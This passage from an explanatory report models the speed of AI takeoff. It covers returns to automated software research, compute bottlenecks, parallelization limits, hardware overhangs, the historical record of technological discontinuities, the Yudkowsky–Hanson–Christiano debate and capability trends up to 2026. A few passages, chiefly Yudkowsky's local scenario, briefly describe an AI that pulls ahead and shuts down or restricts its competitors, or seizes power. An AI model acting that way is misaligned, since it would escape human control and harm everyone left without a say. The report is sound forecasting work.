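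A later calculation shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed growth rates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The next table applies the same formula to other estimates of software progress that they list. Its last column assumes that effort only doubles each year, the low end of the two- to threefold annual growth in staff at leading AI companies.

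| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, pre-training at small scale | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5×, pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3×, pre-training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10×, all stages of training | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Across this range of values, the loop could do anything from fading quickly to exploding within a couple of years. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software has improved. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. It should be an average of the growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending for the third.

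### How quick and how large

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) simulates the loop with compute held constant and research labour proportional to the level of software. Even when r is above 1, the outcome depends on the value of r, on how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over research, and on how much software can improve before it reaches effective limits.

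Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the combined gains from hardware and software at recent rates, but the gains in their simulation come from software alone. If effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, as earlier estimates imply, three years of progress is about a 3,400-fold gain.

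AI 2027's forecast is near the aggressive end of this range. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median scenario. That scenario relies less on estimates of r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help.

The limits on software are probably the weakest input. In a comment on the paper's LessWrong version, its author conceded that these limits are far more uncertain than the simulation allows. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions, and he thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

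### Why research might need more compute

In the standard model, compute only runs AI researchers. Real AI research also uses compute for experiments, so a million AI researchers with no spare chips could not test most of their ideas. The effect on research progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a week. If every finding takes one researcher and one experiment, σ is 0, and hiring a hundred more researchers adds no findings. If a week of careful thought could always replace an experiment, σ would be infinite, and the new researchers would add a hundred findings a week. Real research falls between these two cases.

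Economists usually represent the cases in between with this formula, here with equal weights on compute K and labour L:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling, no matter how many researchers there are. Compute stays at 1 in the next table, and each entry shows how many times faster research goes.

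| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said that with a similar value in AI research, any explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which quotes the argument, notes that economists' estimates for other activities imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the current speed.

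In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions for self-improvement to keep accelerating at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research counts, so r must exceed 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

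### Two answers from four laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changing prices. σ is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. It is above 1 if the company can easily replace one with the other. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind starting in 2014, OpenAI in 2016, Anthropic in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023, all up to 2024.

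The first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers could easily replace compute and that an explosion would need only an r above 1. The second was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The first estimate pairs researchers with raw compute, while the second pairs them with near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments comparable in size to the company's largest training runs. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as they would if compute could replace people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and price-performance 1.5-fold, an experiment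 at a fixed fraction of frontier size costs more than three times as much as it did the year before. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments even as they became more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. Training compute then explains almost all the variation in research compute, which leaves little data for estimating how companies respond to prices. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests a very different split for OpenAI in 2024,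 with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The first estimate has better data behind it, but it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, yet 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. In the formula with equal weights, a value of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times the current speed, which is high but would still eventually stop an explosion on fixed hardware.

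### The case for a late bottleneck

Forethought accepts that compute could eventually hold research back but expects this to happen late. Estimates of σ from manufacturing come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

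Estimates covering longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. A factory might need decades to do this, but AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, for instance by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and improving every part of the software by hand. A σ of 0.7 implies that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than ten times as fast as today, which Forethought finds implausible. Nobody has been able to test that judgement.

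Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. In the LessWrong summary of their report, Eth and Davidson note that training runs and experiments have become more efficient, and that each could take less and less compute or time if this continues.

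One objection is that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which doesn't rise if the frontier advances as fast as efficiency does. Forethought answers that this number has been falling for a decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is a strong argument against treating near-frontier experiments as indispensable, but it is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because the total compute available for smaller experiments grew rapidly over the same period.

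Forethought's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, and it argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above only partly supports that claim. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast at the low end of the range and 32 times as fast at the high end. Both speedups would be dramatic, but a threefold difference would matter to anyone trying to respond.

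Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the ordinary pace of 15-fold a year, 100,000-fold growth would take a little over four years.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Some algorithms may need more compute before they help at all. In the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs described earlier, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. To show what this could mean for a software intelligence explosion, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case where capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T.

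If algorithm quality (A) and training compute (T) are both 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times as good changes nothing, because capability is limited by the smaller number, which is now T. If training compute then also grows tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold. AI researchers on fixed hardware could accumulate much better algorithms with no visible effect until the next data centre opened.

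Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and could test ideas at that scale. If hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Past progress may therefore reflect what developers were looking for, and be a poor guide to what they could find.

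### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model also assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress. The penalty λ reduces the benefit of each doubling, but enough doublings can still produce any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

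Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. He calls this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it lags far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

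A simple extension of the standard model shows how much this could matter. If a tenfold gain in software efficiency lets a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers but use only five times as many productively at once, the loop behaves as if λ were 30% smaller, because five is about 10^0.7. Growth then accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.4. An r of 1.3, one of the values calculated above from growth rates, would exceed the standard threshold of 1 but not this higher one.

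Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, because AI copies share knowledge and results easily. He also thinks developers could eventually make copies that differ more in their thinking than people do. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

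METR ran a related test that varied how much agents spent on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, seemingly because they had used up the easy improvements. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a narrow task, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit or show how agents would do on other problems.

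### Loops through hardware and the economy

Software research doesn't have to sustain itself if it also speeds up other things that feed back into it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive. Ideas get harder to find in their model, so without automation, progress requires ever more research effort. They also include a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research.

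In the model, growth becomes explosive when the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. This can be checked with a table of how strongly each input speeds up its own growth and that of the other inputs. Growth is explosive if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1. Suppose software feeds back on itself with a strength of 0.8 and hardware with a strength of 0.5, so that each would fade alone. If hardware also boosts software with a strength of 0.4, and software boosts hardware with a strength of 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.03, just enough for growth to accelerate.

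In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks, as long as AI automates further tasks quickly enough.

That condition matters because automating the remaining tasks stops the scarce input from limiting the pace. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to achieve that. Because hardware isn't fixed in the simulation, the result is evidence that modest help from other sectors could push a strong software loop into explosive growth, not that software could do it alone.

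Part of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can speed up AI progress before AI has a large effect on the whole economy. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

The standard model starts after AI has taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

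returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is r, the second is the extra research effort a company gets from a more capable model, and the third is the extra capability from more efficient software. Their product measures the effect of one full turn of the loop, in which better software leads to better models, then more research, then still better software.

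They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index's relationship with training compute implies that a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points, which makes the third term about 6.5. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

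Past progress suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

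Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be strengthening. By their figures, its strength is about 0.56. If outside inputs grow steadily, feedback of that strength eventually makes software progress a little more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback.

Two of the authors describe the calibration in their METR note as very loose and a first draft, and changes to its inputs can reverse the verdict or strengthen it:

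- If software efficiency has been growing 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The 9% would then be enough.
- If most of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points instead of being spread over all 16, the recent effect would be about 19% a point, which is also above the threshold.
- The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% a point. Engineers' time is also only part of what research requires, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity does.

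The first two changes are plausible enough that the verdict offers little reassurance. The third is the best reason to accept the verdict for now, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, so they expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the parts that hold it back.

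An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. Self-improvement requires only the abilities that help AI research, such as optimising code, and these could improve rapidly while progress was slower on work whose results are hard to check. A software intelligence explosion could then transform mathematics and programming while affecting the rest of the economy much less. That could change if the systems discovered something that helps everywhere, such as an algorithm that learns new tasks from far fewer examples.

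Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues still had no figure for how much of a company's research budget that represents. A 100-fold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%, and these would have very different effects on the strength of the loop.

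## Which combinations make takeoff gradual and which abrupt

The standard growth model represents hardware as the path of compute over time and modifiability as r, the returns to software research. The next table combines four hardware paths with two values of r, one below the threshold of 1 and one above it. Both columns assume that AI already does all AI research, that software efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, and that λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is 0.5. Each cell gives the shape of software growth, the time to a thousandfold gain, and the further time to a second one.

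| Hardware | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Polynomial: 14 years, then 63 more | Accelerating: 4.8 years, then 2.7 more |
| Linear, adding its starting amount every year | Polynomial, but faster: 7 years, then 16 more | Accelerating: 3.1 years, then 1.2 more |
| Exponential, growing 3.3-fold a year | Exponential in the end: 3.8 years, then 2.7 more | Accelerating: 2.3 years, then 7 months more |
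| Sudden hundredfold jump, then flat | A burst that fades: 17 months, then 6.3 years more | Accelerating from a fast start: 6 months, then 3 months more |

These figures are an illustration calculated from the model's equations, not published estimates, and a different starting rate would change all of them.

With r at 0.7 and flat hardware, each software improvement makes the next one harder by more than it speeds up research. Software still improves, but only polynomially, as about the 4.7th power of elapsed time. Its growth rate falls from threefold a year at the start to 39% a year after ten years. If hardware grows linearly, the power rises to 7, which halves the wait for the first thousandfold gain. Software growth still slows, because the same amount of hardware added each year is a smaller percentage of the total each time.

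If hardware grows exponentially, yearly software growth climbs from threefold towards 16-fold and then stays there. The second thousandfold gain comes sooner than the first even though r is below 1, so observers could easily mistake those years for an explosion. Software growth would start to slow once hardware stopped growing exponentially.

With r at 1.2, software accelerates on any hardware, because each gain adds more research capacity than the next one needs. Hardware affects only the timing. In the equations, software reaches infinity after 10.9 years if hardware is flat, 5.7 if it grows linearly, and 3.4 if it grows exponentially. In practice, something would stop the acceleration sooner, such as a minimum generation time, a shortage of compute for experiments, or a ceiling on software quality.

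Whether r exceeds 1 matters less in the early years than the debate about that threshold suggests. With r at 0.7 and exponentially growing hardware, software reaches a millionfold gain after 6.5 years. With r at 1.2 and flat hardware, the same gain takes 7.5 years.

### A hundredfold jump in compute

The last row of the table represents a hardware overhang. Software's growth rate is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, so a hundredfold jump in compute multiplies that rate by 100^0.5, or 10. The doubling time of software efficiency falls from almost eight months to about three weeks.

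If hardware then stays flat, software follows the path it would have taken without the jump, but ten times as fast. The first year covers ten years of progress and the second covers the next ten. When r is below 1, growth would have slowed over those years anyway, so the boost fades. With r at 0.7, software improves 284-fold in the first year, 12-fold in the second and fivefold in the third. With r at 0.4, it improves 19-fold, 2.3-fold and 1.7-fold over the same three years.

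When r is below 1, the jump boosts growth only temporarily, but software stays more efficient than it would have been without the jump. The factor approaches 100^(r/(1−r)), which is about 22 when r is 0.4 and about 46,000 when r is 0.7. When r is 1.2, the boost to growth doesn't fade, and the equations reach infinity after 13 months instead of 10.9 years.

Some of the gain wouldn't need any new research. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a model trained with 100 times the compute would score about 30 points higher. That is roughly two years of progress at the recent rate.

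No developer could easily obtain enough hardware for a hundredfold jump in compute. Even acquiring every other AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 would have given OpenAI only about nine times as much compute, which by the same formula would make research three times as fast. The formula's exponent is also uncertain. A commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post guesses, partly from poll questions, that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If that also holds for increases, a hundredfold jump would speed research up about sixfold instead of tenfold. But extra hardware can run both experiments and AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments would limit the gain from hardware less than a gain from software alone.

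### Abrupt change without a feedback loop

A takeoff can be abrupt even if AI contributes nothing to AI research, for example when steady progress crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an example from transport. Early aeroplanes flew faster and further every year, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

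A gradual start was even less feasible for ballistic missiles. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than every aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

Digital minds might cross a similar threshold in reliability. Suppose a research project takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A mind that gets 5% of steps wrong completes 0.6% of its projects. Halving its error rate twice raises that to 28%, and halving it twice more raises it to 73%. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore take a mind from nearly useless to worth running in enormous numbers.

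Greenblatt and Mallen list several other routes to very capable AI that don't need an explosive feedback loop. A developer could use an impressive demonstration to raise money for far more chips, or it could find a much better algorithm. Automating research could also bring a single burst of progress that fades but still takes AI past a dangerous level. This last route involves feedback, but it can happen even if r is below 1.

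In Sotala's case where digital minds stay weak until a late breakthrough, change is slow at first and then sudden. Suppose r is 0.7 and hardware stays flat for twenty years. Software growth slows from threefold a year to 21% a year, and people get used to digital minds that are roughly their equals. If a new kind of computer then multiplies compute by 100, software starts growing almost sevenfold a year, faster than it ever has. This is why Sotala argues that nobody could rely on a balance between people and digital minds to last.

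A breakthrough that only made minds easier to modify would work much more slowly. If it raised r to 1.2 after those twenty years and changed nothing else, growth would accelerate from 21% a year, and the equations would take another 62 years to reach infinity. A software breakthrough has a sudden effect only if it immediately makes minds much better or much cheaper.

### Feedback without an abrupt takeoff

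People already improve through a slow feedback loop. Sotala notes that new technologies and forms of organisation have helped people develop still better ones, although the core of the human brain has stayed the same. Yudkowsky cites a claim that productivity in developed countries, after allowing for extra labour and capital, grew about 0.75% a year until the mid-1970s and 0.25% a year after that. Growth at either rate is exponential, but even at the higher rate, productivity takes 93 years to double.

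An AI loop could be gradual because r is well below 1, because each round takes a long time, or because the part that AI can improve is already near its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI may help most with work like this because a computer can easily check the results, so the first gains from automation could be impressive but soon run out.

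A loop can also speed up progress without changing the shape of the growth curve. In Forethought's analysis, Ord considers what would happen if AI made research ten times as fast. Exponential progress would stay exponential, so there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense. But every year would bring a decade of progress at the old speed, which Ord thinks could be dangerously fast.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

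Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that a single project races ahead of everyone else. In the extreme local case that Yudkowsky describes, there are only a few leading projects, which keep their research secret and whose systems are too different to exchange improvements. One project then finds an algorithm that lets its AI improve itself, and a seven-day lead grows until the AI can shut down or restrict its competitors.

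In the extreme global case, many projects sell one another improvements, and nobody solves 90% of a problem before somebody else has solved 88% of it. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the whole economy of AIs and researchers, so no single system can take off on its own. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he says Hanson hasn't confirmed it as a fair account. Growth would still be very fast, with the world economy doubling in months in Hanson's model.

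Much of the dispute is about how easily improvements spread. China's economy was growing about 8% a year when Australia's was growing about 3%, even though Australia had more knowledge to build on. Yudkowsky's explanation is that ideas cross borders, so a poorer country can import what others have already discovered. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to another species. An AI project that kept its discoveries to itself could pull ahead of its rivals in the same way.

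Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mostly because he expected self-improvement to bring very large returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would be likely to make the same discovery in that time. He was less sure that AI systems would stay incompatible. Hanson expected good methods to displace most competing designs, and open-source chess programs had already improved faster by sharing algorithms. This moved Yudkowsky somewhat towards Hanson's position.

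Hanson has been closer to right on that point so far, because the leading language models all use variants of the same network design. But companies now publish little about how they train their best models, which fits Yudkowsky's case better.

Faster research would also make any lead matter more. At the usual pace of about 15-fold a year in effective compute, a project six months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If both projects progress ten times as fast, six months equals five years of progress at the usual pace, and the gap grows to about 760,000-fold. Forethought lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. So a takeoff could start global and become local as it sped up, if improvements spread no faster than before.

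Christiano expects progress to be continuous but very fast. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy and attract a lot of investment. His definition of a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of world output, which means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. His slow takeoff would therefore be faster than anything in economic history, and he differs from Yudkowsky mainly about how much warning people would get.

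A reply to Greenblatt and Mallen makes a similar case from the history of AI. It argues that progress has come from increasing hardware, spending and algorithms together, and that hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved. The commenter sees no reason for that gap to widen sharply just as AI becomes capable of seizing power. Another comment on the same post estimates a roughly 50% chance that a software explosion is feasible, meaning a gain of more than 500-fold in effective compute above the trend. The past might be a poor guide if AI research is automated, because better algorithms could then add to the supply of researchers, which they couldn't do when all the researchers were people.

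Hardware affects this dispute too. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that a developer that needed AI to expand chip production would depend on companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. ASML and the Dutch government would then have some say over AI, and everyone would see that AI was transforming industry. A takeoff on existing chips could stay inside one company, so the combination of flat hardware and r above 1 best fits Yudkowsky's local scenario.

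### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with around ninety suggested cases. They then studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the energy of explosives.

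The study measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is a 95-year discontinuity. The study counts discontinuities of more than 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously breaks from it.

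| | Substantial | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the robust large discontinuities. Nuclear weapons produced the most striking one. According to Grace, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. They relied on a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material, and a huge increase in spending.

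Large jumps happen but are uncommon. On average, each trend had about one robust large discontinuity per thousand years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A separate tally, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met the standard for robust and large, that would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied.

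Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, didn't produce one either, although the study had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

This evidence supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky, but it is weaker for a technology that improves as fast as AI because the study measures jumps in years of progress. If a system's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or more than a hundred-thousandfold gain. A jump worth three years would make the time horizon about 35 times as long at once, and the study wouldn't count it. A takeoff could therefore be abrupt for everyone living through it without any jump that the study would count as a discontinuity.

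The counts also depend on the curve researchers expect. The *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of warships had more closely followed a curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace reports that the ship lost money for years and that nobody built a larger one for about forty years. The accelerating trend seems to have ended when such large ships stopped being worth building, long before engineers reached a physical limit.

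Grace also noticed that growth is often faster after a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A breakthrough in digital minds could also speed up later progress, and that might matter more than the jump.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since, which looks more like the effect of a new training method,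 such as the one behind the reasoning models of 2024, than continuous acceleration.

A straight line on this index still represents exponential growth in effective compute. If multiplying effective compute by ten adds 15 points, then a rise of 14 points a year means effective compute is growing about 8.6-fold a year.

METR's time horizons have accelerated more clearly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. It found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its tracker already gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a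 time horizon of at least 16 hours, so these tasks couldn't show any further acceleration.

Time horizons can also accelerate when the underlying improvement is steady. Suppose a system's risk of failure per hour of work falls from 4% to 3%, 2% and then 1%. Its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, rises from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. If the risk fell to zero, the time horizon would be infinite. Forethought points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. It could still lack creativity or learn slowly.

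Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration of progress caused by AI and reported finding none. This is useful evidence that a dramatic takeoff isn't already under way, but it isn't much evidence about r. In the illustration above, with r at 1.2 and flat hardware, software's growth rate takes five and a half years to double. With r at 0.7 and exponential hardware, it doubles in about three years. An explosive loop could therefore go years without producing a twofold acceleration, while a loop that can't sustain itself could produce one.

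Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the index has been rising without a matching gain in the ability the feedback loop depends on most. That would fit the mixed results Cunningham and colleagues found in companies' own reports, where models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems. However, one company's tasks are limited evidence about the whole field, and scores on a test can stay flat for a while before a model is good enough to pass.

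The wider economy shows little sign of Hanson's rapid doublings or Christiano's 19% growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Both views describe what happens once AI can do a large share of all work, so these findings don't count against either yet.

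Among the combinations in the table, the simplest fit to the record is exponential hardware growth with r below 1, plus a one-time gain from a new method in 2024. Computing power has grown severalfold a year, and capabilities have risen steadily with it. But r above 1 fits almost as well, because its effects appear only once AI does most of the research. While people supply most of the ideas and judgement, the number of researchers depends mainly on hiring, so both columns of the table predict similar growth. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but they find that it is getting stronger. METR's researchers list several reasons an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

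Measurement error also makes acceleration harder to detect. If AI took over all research tomorrow with r at 1.2 and hardware stayed flat, software would be growing only about 10% faster after a year. Epoch AI's two estimates of recent progress, 14 and 15 points a year, differ by about 7%.

Researchers could learn much more about which column applies from a slowdown in hardware growth than from another year of fast growth, which can produce acceleration whether r is above or below 1. If compute stopped growing once AI systems were doing most of the research, software progress would start to slow with r below 1 and keep speeding up with r above 1. Companies could run a smaller version of this test now by giving teams of AI researchers a fixed amount of compute for several rounds of improvement and measuring whether each round gains more than the last.
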